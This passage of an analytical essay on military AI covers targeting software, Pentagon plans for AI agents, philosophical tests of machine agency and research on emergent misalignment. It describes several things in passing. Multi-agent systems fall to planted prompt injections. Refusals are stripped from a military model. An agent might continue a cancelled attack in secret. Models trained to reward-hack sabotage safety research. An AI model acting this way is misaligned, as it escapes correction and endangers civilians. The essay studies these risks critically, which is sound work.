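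Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections from computer vision and find patterns over time. He said the models can help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible courses of action.

In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an assistant about conditions on an invented battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and moves parts of the plan forward from the same screen. CSIS describes the video as an illustration of planned capabilities. In March 2026, Palantir published examples in which an assistant received detections from a drone's sensors and recommended next steps. These prepared examples show what the software can do, but not how often staff rely on it in a war.

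Reports from the Iran war are less detailed. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources confirming that US forces used Claude in the attack, but the Pentagon hasn't said exactly how. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, for CNN, cites multiple sources familiar with US operations and reports that tools like Claude sifted through data to flag potential targets for commanders. That sounds like a bigger role than in Defense One's account, where language models mainly help users operate other parts of the platform.

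Both accounts could describe the same work. Suppose an officer types "show me missile launchers within 20 kilometres of this road", and the model turns the sentence into a database search. One person might call this operating the software, and another might say flagging targets. The model's role would matter much more if it had also judged which search results were really launchers, but it isn't clear from public accounts whether it did.

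### The Pentagon's plans for agents

The Pentagon wants AI to do much more than answer questions. Its AI strategy memo of 9 January (Department of War, 2026) sets up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another is to work out how to use agents in ordinary office work. Each project had six months to give its first demonstration.

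The memo doesn't define "kill chain execution", which could mean anything from drafting an order to sending one to a weapon. It does require officials to track how fast the projects put software into use, and it calls for suppliers to make their newest models available to the military within 30 days of public release.

The memo also states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", but it doesn't define alignment. The word could have its AI research meaning, which is getting a system to do what people intend, or it could mean agreement between departments. If the memo uses the research meaning, the Pentagon has accepted that some of its models may not behave as intended.

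| Work | Basis for the claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | Palantir's documentation, via CSIS | Available to users |
| Running assistants with tools | Palantir's documentation, via CSIS | Available to users |
| Sifting data to flag possible targets | Lyngaas's anonymous sources | Reported use in the Iran war |
| Finding patterns in detections, drafting courses of action | Batir and Palantir's demonstrations | Described and demonstrated |
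| Running agents from planning to "kill chain execution" | Department of War | Planned |

### How an agent differs from a detector or a ranking

A detector takes an image and outputs boxes. Ranking software sorts a list of aircraft by a rule that somebody wrote. In both cases, people have decided in advance what the software will look at and what kind of answer it will give.

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model receives an instruction, writes a plan and requests a tool, such as a database search. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model uses the result to select its next step, and the loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or that the model needs help.

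Suppose an officer asks an agent to find out whether a truck that turned off into the trees is carrying a rocket launcher. The agent might begin with the drone video, but branches hide the truck. It then searches intercepted calls from the area and finds one about a delivery to a farmhouse. The call doesn't reveal what was delivered, so the agent requests a radar image from another aircraft. When the image arrives, the agent has to decide whether to report an answer, look further or ask the officer. Nobody told it to check the calls, chose the aircraft for it or specified how much evidence would be enough.

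*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) shows with an example why commanders would want an agent. During an operation, a commander says that a hostage may be on one of several trucks. An agent could search all the available sensor data and notice that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing. Older software couldn't do this unless somebody had programmed the goal in advance.

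An agent that chooses its own steps can also fail in new ways. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and a task takes 20 steps, it will finish without an error only 67% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 98%, so small improvements in a model can make a large difference on long tasks. In practice, an agent can notice a mistake and correct it, or make one early that misleads it for the rest of the task.

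An enemy can also try to plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which attacks on groups of communicating agents succeeded up to 100% of the time when the agents had no adequate safeguards. The paper's own design for Brazil's armed forces, which is still only a concept, limits each agent to certain tools and data. A human must approve any recommendation that would affect a weapon, and the agents can't carry out attacks themselves.

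### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that an approval gate wouldn't be enough. The argument is based on four features that make agents useful in war and also move some decisions from people to software.

| Feature | What an agent might do | What people may no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another sensor, or proceed with less certainty, without asking | When the evidence is good enough |
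| Interpretation | Read a video, a patrol report and an intercepted message that disagree, and explain the difference | What conflicting reports mean |
| Goal-directedness | Break "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller tasks and reorder them when a new aircraft appears | What the order requires at each moment |
| Memory | Rate an area as more dangerous because a similar radar pattern came before an ambush | Which past events are relevant |

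The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Data fusion and intelligence analysis are among the main things that determine why forces strike one target rather than another.
2. When language-model agents do this work, their four features move its important judgements from people to software.
3. Human judgement in the kill chain is adequate only if it forms a meaningful part of the explanation and justification of the outcome.
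4. Approving a target on the basis of evidence that an agent selected doesn't meet that standard.

Therefore, armed forces can't use such agents for these jobs in lethal operations and still have the "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that the UN expert group's draft text calls for.

The first premise is hard to deny after Minab, where a wrong database entry mattered more than anything the reviewers did. The second is easier to challenge. Davidovic writes that even if designers set fixed rules for when an agent must consult a person, a language model would have to interpret them. But the software that carries out the model's requests can also enforce rules, such as blocking a drone from moving until an officer enters a code, whatever the model has written. Davidovic recommends building in such checks, so some of the transfer seems to come from how people design an agent rather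 than from the four features.

There is little public evidence that agents already do this work, as the paper acknowledges. Its main example is Lattice, a platform from the American company Anduril that merges data from thousands of sensors, but Davidovic knows of no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. The argument that such agents are coming rests on their use in other industries, the January strategy and a $100 million Pentagon prize for software that lets people direct groups of uncrewed vehicles in plain language. Maven Agent Studio adds some support because it shows that a targeting platform has assistants with tools, though it doesn't show that they merge sensor data there.

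### Objections and replies

People also exercise judgement when they design and test an agent, and some policies already count this as human control. Davidovic accepts that a person needn't make every decision. But an agent that sets its own sub-goals and uses its memory to change its plans may act in ways neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain. This reply depends on how much distance between a human judgement and a strike is too much. Davidovic calls this one of the most important questions in the debate but doesn't propose a limit, so a critic could accept the reasoning and still think a well-tested agent keeps human judgement close enough to the strike.

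Another objection is that people could supervise agents while they work. Davidovic replies that agents process too much data too quickly, so the supervisor would have to be another AI system, which would do some interpreting of its own. Davidovic leaves open whether human oversight of that supervising system would be enough.

Direct supervision of an agent that filters reports would be hard. Suppose the agent reads 10,000 reports a day, passes 50 to an officer and wrongly discards 20 important ones. Reading all the discarded reports at a minute each would take about 166 hours. Staff could read a random sample of 200 in under three and a half hours, but it would contain, on average, only 0.4 important reports. Samples taken over several weeks would show how often the agent wrongly discards reports, but they would rarely recover an important one in time to affect a decision about a target that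 night.

The most common defence of these systems is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic responds with an example. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near a murder and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charges, but an innocent person faces trial because of the officer's choice of evidence.

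The analogy is good, but it describes two people. Commanders have always relied on evidence selected by their staff, and nobody concludes that their approval is meaningless. With an agent, no person selects the evidence. That is a serious problem if human judgement is meant to ensure that someone can answer for a mistake. If it is meant to protect civilians, the important comparison is between the agent's errors and those of the staff it replaces, and the paper measures neither.

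Davidovic considers a ban on these uses unrealistic and instead recommends better testing, including tests of people and agents working together. Davidovic also warns governments against treating human judgement as their main safeguard where it can't have much effect.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an analyst used AI to produce a false US intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed this in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

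*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest retelling. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to put this answer into the standard intelligence report format, and the result circulated within the military.

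The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was really carrying.

The story relies on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". That is the source's judgement of what might have followed. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN, and Central Command had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

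The case supports Davidovic's first premise, since a mistake in the analysis nearly determined what armed forces did. It also shows that human review can still work, since officials caught the error by going back to the evidence behind the report. Rereading the report more carefully might not have helped, because its familiar format made it look like ordinary intelligence work. According to CNN, the military has no single standard for checking AI-produced information.

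Nothing in the story suggests that the chatbot wanted a confrontation with China. It could just as easily have made the same error about a shipment of tractor parts. People asked about the cargo, passed on the answer and decided to send the aircraft.

### Whose objectives a model carries

Several groups of people make choices that shape a model like Claude. Its developers first train it to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. The penalty is usually the same as for the spam filter, calculated here from the probability the model assigned to the actual next word. This formula doesn't reward the model for winning a war, even if many of the texts are about war.

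Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The company that sells the model also sets terms of service, which can forbid uses that the model would not refuse. Finally, the user supplies the immediate aim. An officer could give a model a list of 40 buildings and ask which ones to strike first. The officer could also give the same model the same list and ask which buildings might be schools, which could save lives that the first question puts at risk.

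The same model can work for opposing sides in a war, and any preference it might have for one side doesn't necessarily stop it from helping the other. In September 2026, according to Schuler, Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked actor that had used Claude to gather information on US naval forces and build targeting material. In the same year, US forces were using Claude in their war against Iran.

Suppliers can change a model after a customer has come to depend on it. Wei and Shu warn that even a beneficial update may change the errors a model makes or the requests it will handle, and they want armed forces to be able to go back to an earlier version. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models adds to the problem, because staff may learn where a model tends to go wrong in one month's exercises and then have to use a different model in war.

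### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over who may limit what a model does. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir that began in November 2024. Claude powered Maven's language-model tools. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million.

The January strategy ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts and to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. When Anthropic renegotiated its contract, it insisted on keeping its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

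After the talks failed, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, as Fortune (2026) reported in March. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using Claude in their military work. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received that label before. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the Iran war.

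Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts have reached opposite results:

- **San Francisco.** A federal judge suspended one designation in March and ruled against it in August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.
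- **Washington, D.C.** An appeals court refused in April to pause the other designation, though it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk covered by the law, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Anthropic was considering a further challenge.

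The September ruling is the more important one in practice, because the surviving designation supports restrictions on both the military and its contractors.

The Pentagon has turned to other suppliers. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would become available in Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said that connecting a new model to classified systems takes a lot of work and that the department would never again depend on a single model. Palantir says its software can work with many models.

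Anthropic's limits would not have kept Claude out of targeting. A model that flags possible targets for people to approve isn't a fully autonomous weapon, so the work that Lyngaas's sources described seems compatible with those limits. If Davidovic is right, this is a weakness in where the company drew the line, because the choice of evidence can matter more than who gives the final approval. The limit on fully autonomous weapons still covers those that attack without human approval, which US policy permits after senior review.

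### Military models that refuse less

Armed forces can also avoid a supplier's limits by using models built for them. EdgeRunner AI, an American company, trained an open model from OpenAI on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trained model matched or beat GPT-5, then a leading model, on most of the company's own military tests. It is also small enough to run on a device with no network connection.

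Greater military knowledge did not make the model more likely to answer military questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested it on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. It answered only 3%, the same share as the original OpenAI model. Across 31 general-purpose models, the share answered ranged from 1.5% to 66.7%.

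The company then altered its model to suppress refusals, and the share of prompts it answered rose to 69.5%. Scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. The researchers concluded that eliminating refusals entirely would require deeper training.

The veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse, so these rates don't reflect ordinary military use. The test also measured only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right. And a company that builds military models benefits from showing that general ones are unsuitable. Refusals are still a real problem, because soldiers need to understand how terrorists operate to defend against them, and a refusal could delay them in an emergency.

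The researchers want models to answer every legitimate query. But the wording of a query often doesn't show whether its purpose is legitimate, and a model trained never to refuse would presumably help with an unlawful attack as readily as with a lawful one. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and if the model never refuses, that duty rests entirely on the people who use it.

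## Whether any of these systems has a combat goal

Even a language model that answers every military query helps with an attack only because someone asked it to. Whether that model, or any other part of the kill chain, has a combat goal depends partly on what counts as evidence of a goal. Three tests from philosophy and computer science suit targeting systems well because they don't require settling whether a machine is conscious.

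### Three tests

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. You can work from its physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the heat. You can work from its design, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. Or you can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. This works on people most of the time. It also works on a chess program, since a good player who knows nothing about its code can guess that it will choose one of the few sensible moves.

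Correctly predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing a goal to it isn't enough to show that it has one. A lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett excludes it because everyone already knew it would stay put, so the supposed desire adds no predictive power. For a weapon, the test is whether ascribing a goal to it predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism does.

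In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a test based on cause and effect. Under their test, something is an agent if it would change its rule for choosing actions if those actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse reaches the side it heads for with a probability of 0.75 and slips to the other side the rest of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

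0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four, heading right gives it a chance of only 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so it should head left. A mouse that is after the cheese and has had time to learn about the new ice will switch. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't change when the pipe gets wider, so blocking water isn't its goal.

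The result depends on what you include in the system. If a heater starts to cool the room instead of warming it, the thermostat will keep switching it on and the room will get colder, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to a changed world but the finished program usually doesn't.

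Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, don't offer a single pass mark. They rate a system from 0 to 5 on each of four properties:

- **Autonomy** is how much the system does without outside direction. At level 1 it performs a single automated task, and at level 5 it performs all tasks without oversight.
- **Efficacy** is how much it can change its surroundings. The rating is higher if it acts physically than if it acts only through people.
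- **Goal complexity** runs from no goal at all, through one goal pursued directly, to setting its own goals and interpreting vague ones.
- **Generality** is the range of tasks it can handle.

They rate a Waymo self-driving car at 4 for the first three properties and 2 for generality. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because it can't affect anything outside the game. A system rated 0 for goal complexity isn't an agent, whatever its other ratings.

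### The tests applied

The ratings in the last four columns are rough estimates. The language-model agent's ratings are those Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, so a current agent would probably score higher. They designed the scales for AI systems, so the scales fit a military organisation less well.

| System | Does ascribing a goal help to predict it? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
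|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | No | No | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lavender | No | No | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Weapon matching | Hardly | Only if people enter new costs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Drone locked onto a target | A little | Not with a simple controller | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Language-model agent | Yes, during a task | Often, if it learns of the change | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Whole military organisation | Yes | Yes, though sometimes slowly | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

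A tank detector trained mostly on desert footage can be expected to do badly in snow, and it won't look for clearer pictures, as it might if it wanted to find tanks. Similarly, Lavender's flagging of rescue workers is what you would expect from a program trained to match a list that included some of them. A desire to find militants would not obviously explain it.

The software that matches aircraft to targets is a less clear case. If you treat the flight times as its environment, the program passes Kenton and colleagues' test, because it produces a new plan when someone enters new times. But it would make the same plan if every strike drove a hundred new recruits to the enemy, since nothing in its calculation measures that. Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables can decide whether an agent appears in the analysis. For a combat goal, those variables must include something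 about combat, and flight times alone don't. Dennett's test gives a similar result, because someone who thought the program wanted to hit targets would be surprised that it sends no aircraft once a programmer deletes the rule that every target must get one.

The language-model agent does much better. Nobody can easily predict from its internal numbers whether it will search the intercepted calls or request a radar image, but someone who knows it is trying to find out what a truck is carrying can make a good guess. Its internal numbers usually stay fixed while it works, but that need not make it fail the causal test. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person, in ordinary language, that their actions now have different effects, and you can often tell a language model too. If an officer writes that requests to a certain aircraft are going to the wrong crew, a competent agent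 will use another aircraft.

So such an agent can have a goal in a fairly full sense during a task. If the task is to plan an attack, the agent has a combat goal, though it adopted that goal from the person who gave the instruction.

The table also shows that a system can have a strong effect without having a goal. Lavender has no goal, but its estimated efficacy is higher than the weapon-matching program's because, according to the officers, its output strongly influenced whom people decided to bomb.

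### The drone and the thermostat

The locked-on drone is the hardest of these machines to judge. It changes course when the truck turns, so it seems to have a goal in the sense defined at the start, an outcome that it adjusts its actions to bring about. But the outcome its controller is designed to produce is a small gap between two points in an image.

Reversing the controls shows how little the simplest kind of controller can adapt. Suppose the target is 80 pixels from the aim point and each correction normally removes a quarter of the gap. If someone swaps two wires so that steering left turns the drone right, each correction adds a quarter instead. The gap grows to 100 pixels, then 125, then about 156, until the target leaves the picture. A human pilot would soon notice and steer the other way, but the controller keeps widening the gap.

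Engineers can build controllers that estimate how a vehicle is responding and adjust to damage. A drone with such a controller could pass this version of the test without any information about whether the truck is military.

Dennett treats the thermostat as about the most minimal case of something with beliefs and desires that is worth considering. One reason is that the same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different parts. Nothing inside it is specifically about heat. Similarly, software that keeps a drone aimed at a truck could keep a camera aimed at a skier. The drone is a weapon because it carries an explosive, and a person chose the truck as its target.

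*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests when it is useful to describe behaviour in terms of goals. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different things it senses, and no single chemical explanation covers all of them. The goal of getting food unites behaviour that would otherwise look unrelated. With a simple lock-on drone, one feedback rule already explains all the steering. A driver it is chasing, with no time to learn about controllers, might still do well to think "it wants to hit me", since that is enough to suggest getting behind a wall.

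In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) distinguishes agents from non-agents by their flexibility. A sunflower turns to follow the sun but isn't an agent, because the only variation it has to handle is the sun's changing angle. A simple robot that stands fallen cups and bottles upright can be an agent, because it has to adjust to the size, shape, distance and direction of each object. A basic drone locked onto a target seems closer to the sunflower. Ukraine's drones that search an area and choose which vehicle to attack are closer to the robot, and a group of drones that divided up targets among themselves would be closer still.

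Dennett describes how a thermostat could gradually become a better candidate for having a goal. It could be given an eye that notices people shivering, the ability to buy its own fuel and a way to check the draught-proofing. Each addition would make it harder to use for anything except keeping a room warm. A drone could similarly gain the ability to wait for a better moment, approach from behind a hill, notice that soldiers are surrendering or break off when a truck it is attacking turns out to be an ambulance.

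Some of those additions would save lives. To spare an ambulance, a weapon has to be able to distinguish it from a military truck and revise its plan. So the more agent-like of two weapons isn't always the more dangerous one. But the same abilities would let a weapon keep pursuing a badly chosen target that a simple drone would have lost.

### The organisation as an agent

Unlike the drone, an armed force can cancel an attack, replace a weapon that doesn't work and make a new plan when the enemy changes tactics. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some organisations are agents in their own right. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises their view, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. People meet these conditions with beliefs and desires,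 and List and Pettit think that companies, governments and churches can meet them too.

List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that social scientists can't explain what states and firms do without treating them as agents, as when they model the Cold War as a game between two players. If an explanation can't do without a property, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real, so the agency of states and firms may be more than a figure of speech. He doesn't extend this to every group that acts together. When workers strike, for example, the agents are still the individual workers.

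On this account, most targeting software has a modest role. Databases, detections and maps hold much of what the organisation believes. Orders and priority lists express what it is trying to do, and its crews and weapons act on them. A software error can therefore give the organisation a false belief without changing its goals.

An organisation's beliefs can also differ from those of the people in it. List notes that in extreme cases a group may hold a position that none of its members hold. Minab was a milder case, since one analyst had noticed the change that was missing from the official record.

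The response to the strike is good evidence that the people, rather than Maven, had the ability to adapt. After learning that their process had sent missiles to a school, they tightened the procedures and altered the software to check intelligence, The Yeshiva World reported. This is roughly the kind of change that Kenton and colleagues test for, because the organisation changed how it chose its actions after learning that their effect differed from what it expected. Maven changed only because people altered it, as a thermostat changes when an engineer rewires it. There is no sign that it would have started checking for old records on its own.

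The changes don't show which goal the organisation was serving, since it may have wanted to protect civilians, stop wasting missiles or avoid another scandal, and any of these would have led to better checks. A sceptic can also say that only individual officers and engineers adapted, and that "the organisation" is just a name for them. Pettit answers that a group agent has procedures for updating its views and plans, and that these keep working when its members change. The US military fits this description fairly well. It can replace a commander during a war and continue the same campaign. It can also replace software. The Pentagon ordered its staff to phase out Claude and looked for other models without giving up its aims in Iran, which would be hard to explain if those aims had belonged to Claude.

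#### Could the parts have a goal without the people?

Judging a system only by its parts can mislead, as an example from Kenton and colleagues shows. Some reinforcement-learning programs have two components: a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which chooses the action the critic rates highest. If you model only the critic as an agent, the program will seem not to be trying to influence the outside world, although the two components together clearly are. Similarly, finding no combat goal in the detector, the ranking program or the drone doesn't prove that a chain made from them has none.

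If a designer connected these three directly, so that every detected truck went onto a list and the program at the top level launched a drone at each entry, the chain would find and destroy trucks without anyone choosing them. It would keep attacking them even if they were delivering food, and it wouldn't try anything else if the drones kept missing. It would be extremely dangerous but would still fail the causal test. The result could be different if the designer added a capable language-model agent with orders to keep the area clear of vehicles and permission to change the other parts, because the system might then adapt without people.

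It is also the people who make today's organisations agents of the human kind. Pettit argues that members must knowingly go along with their roles, even if unwillingly. A detector can't do this, so it is better described as the organisation's equipment than as a member. The question may be harder for more capable systems. The programme for the Institute for Ethics in AI's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, held at Oxford in July 2025, included the questions of whether AI systems could be members of group agents and how their presence might affect the group's responsibilities.

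Calling an armed force an agent doesn't excuse the people in it. List holds that individuals can be responsible for what a group does if they carry out its actions, authorise them or design its structure. In targeting, those responsible could include the officer who approves a strike, the commander who sets the limits and the developer who decides what a screen will show.

He thinks we may need to hold the organisation responsible too, because otherwise some of the blame can disappear. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and killed almost 200 people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts didn't hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

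### From military AI to the orthogonality thesis

Military AI can look like a practical demonstration of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, on which high intelligence could go with nearly any final goal (something an agent pursues for its own sake). The argument goes:

1. States build AI systems to perform lethal functions.
2. A lethal function is a final goal.
3. Therefore, people can and will build capable AI systems with lethal final goals.

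States do build systems with lethal functions, but a lethal function is not the same as a final goal. People can give a truck detector a different job without changing anything inside it. If its function were its final goal, its goal would change whenever a new officer put it to a different use. People use the word "objective" for both functions and goals, which makes this problem easier to miss.

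A language-model agent ordered to plan an attack is a better candidate for having a combat goal, because it can pursue the attack through several steps. But this doesn't make the attack its final goal. If an officer cancelled the order halfway through, an agent that was trying to follow the officer's instructions would stop, while one that wanted the attack for its own sake would have a reason to continue, perhaps in secret. Both might have written the same plan up to that point, so we can't tell which kind an agent is from how hard it works on a lethal task.

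These systems also differ from the kind of agent the thesis is about. A program that ranks aircraft by flight time shows very little about what a highly intelligent agent could want. Lavender and the locked-on drone would be just as possible if the thesis were false.

Even better evidence would not support the conclusion that people *will* build such agents. Armed forces have a strong reason not to build them on purpose, because a weapon that valued killing for its own sake would be a liability at a ceasefire, or whenever its commander wanted to spare a bridge for later use. Commanders generally want systems that attack and stop when ordered. Armed forces could still end up with such an agent by mistake, but that claim needs a separate argument.

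The remaining evidence is about people, who want capable AI for lethal work, are paying for it and will accept some risk that it misbehaves. In its January strategy, the Pentagon explicitly ranked the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment". Davidovic quotes the Pentagon's announcement of a $100 million prize for software that lets people state desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. That is close to asking for software that will adopt a commander's goal and work out how to achieve it.

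This evidence shows that some people would entrust a capable AI with killing. It supports a more limited conclusion than the original argument. If agents become the most effective way to carry out lethal tasks, some states will probably use them, whether or not anyone understands the agents' goals well.

### If the function does the harm

Someone could accept all of this and reply that whether the software had a goal makes no difference to the victims, such as a family bombed because of a wrong entry in a database. On this view, what matters is how the software functions, and arguing about goals distracts from the people being killed.

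The systems behind the best-documented mistakes in Gaza and Iran don't seem to have had combat goals. Wood and colleagues add that whether a system's use is permissible usually depends far more on the context and the limits on its use than on the system itself. Someone who wants to prevent another Minab should probably worry about old records and hurried reviews before asking whether the software has combat goals.

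A system's goals matter when people try to correct it. If bad data causes a tool to recommend striking a school, correcting the data should remove the recommendation. A capable agent that wanted the strike could respond by looking for other evidence against the building or sending the request to a less careful officer. The two systems might cause the same harm until somebody notices the mistake, but very different harm afterward. So the reply gives a good reason to regulate functions, but it can't repair the argument for orthogonality, which is about goals.

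### If tools turn into agents

A more troubling reply is that the systems may not stay narrow. The writer Gwern Branwen made the general case in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent can act without waiting for a person to read its advice and carry it out, so a business or an army that uses agents will tend to beat one that doesn't. Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what data to collect, calculations to run and experiments to try. If so, even people who only want good answers will have a reason to build agents.

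Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, took the opposing view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task, with some developing new services. People could combine these services to do almost anything without building a single agent with long-range goals of its own. Drexler accepted that some services would act as agents, but within limits on their time, resources and scope, like a contractor hired to build one house.

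Targeting systems give some support to both Drexler's and Gwern's accounts. The Maven Smart System resembles Drexler's picture, with separate components for detection, ranking and messages, and people assigning their tasks. Ukraine's drones fit Gwern's account of competition, since jamming led makers to automate the last part of the pilot's job. But many Ukrainian units instead chose fibre-optic cables, which keep the pilot in control, so competition to overcome jamming doesn't always lead to more autonomy.

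A small change can turn a tool into an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can rate higher on their scales when developers add tools, memory or access to a new environment. They rated ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, at 2 for both autonomy and efficacy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at 3 for both.

Gwern seems to have been right about the direction, but so far Drexler's description of bounded tasks fits military use better than the idea of a machine with its own long-term aims. The bounds could widen, however. An agent ordered to identify one truck can finish in minutes, while one ordered to maintain control of the air over a region might run for months, set thousands of smaller goals and treat a loss of its sensors or its connection as an obstacle. Its commander could still cancel the order, at least in principle, but until then the agent would behave much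 like one with its own combat goal, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

### If narrow training spreads

The remaining reply is that training a system for one bad purpose may also change it in ways nobody intended. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. The researchers further trained GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The examples didn't mention harming people or AI taking power.

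The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and about 6% of the time on a broader set. Some of these answers praised the idea of AI enslaving humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers on the selected set.

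Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Nor, for the most part, did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone wasn't enough. What the examples imply about the assistant seems to matter, and in the original data it was putting its users at risk without telling them.

Later studies found the effect in other settings:

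- **Bad advice.** Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a very small model with half a billion adjustable values.
- **An internal cause and a remedy.** Researchers at OpenAI (Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) found a pattern of activity inside the model that they linked to a "toxic persona". Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.
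- **Cheating in training.** At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks to earn rewards. When they later asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated.

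These results matter little for detectors, Lavender or weapon matching. A detector can mark an object in the wrong place, but it has no way to express general hostility to people, and developers didn't build it from a model that had learned about human motives from large amounts of text. The experiments are relevant to language models that armed forces adapt for military work.

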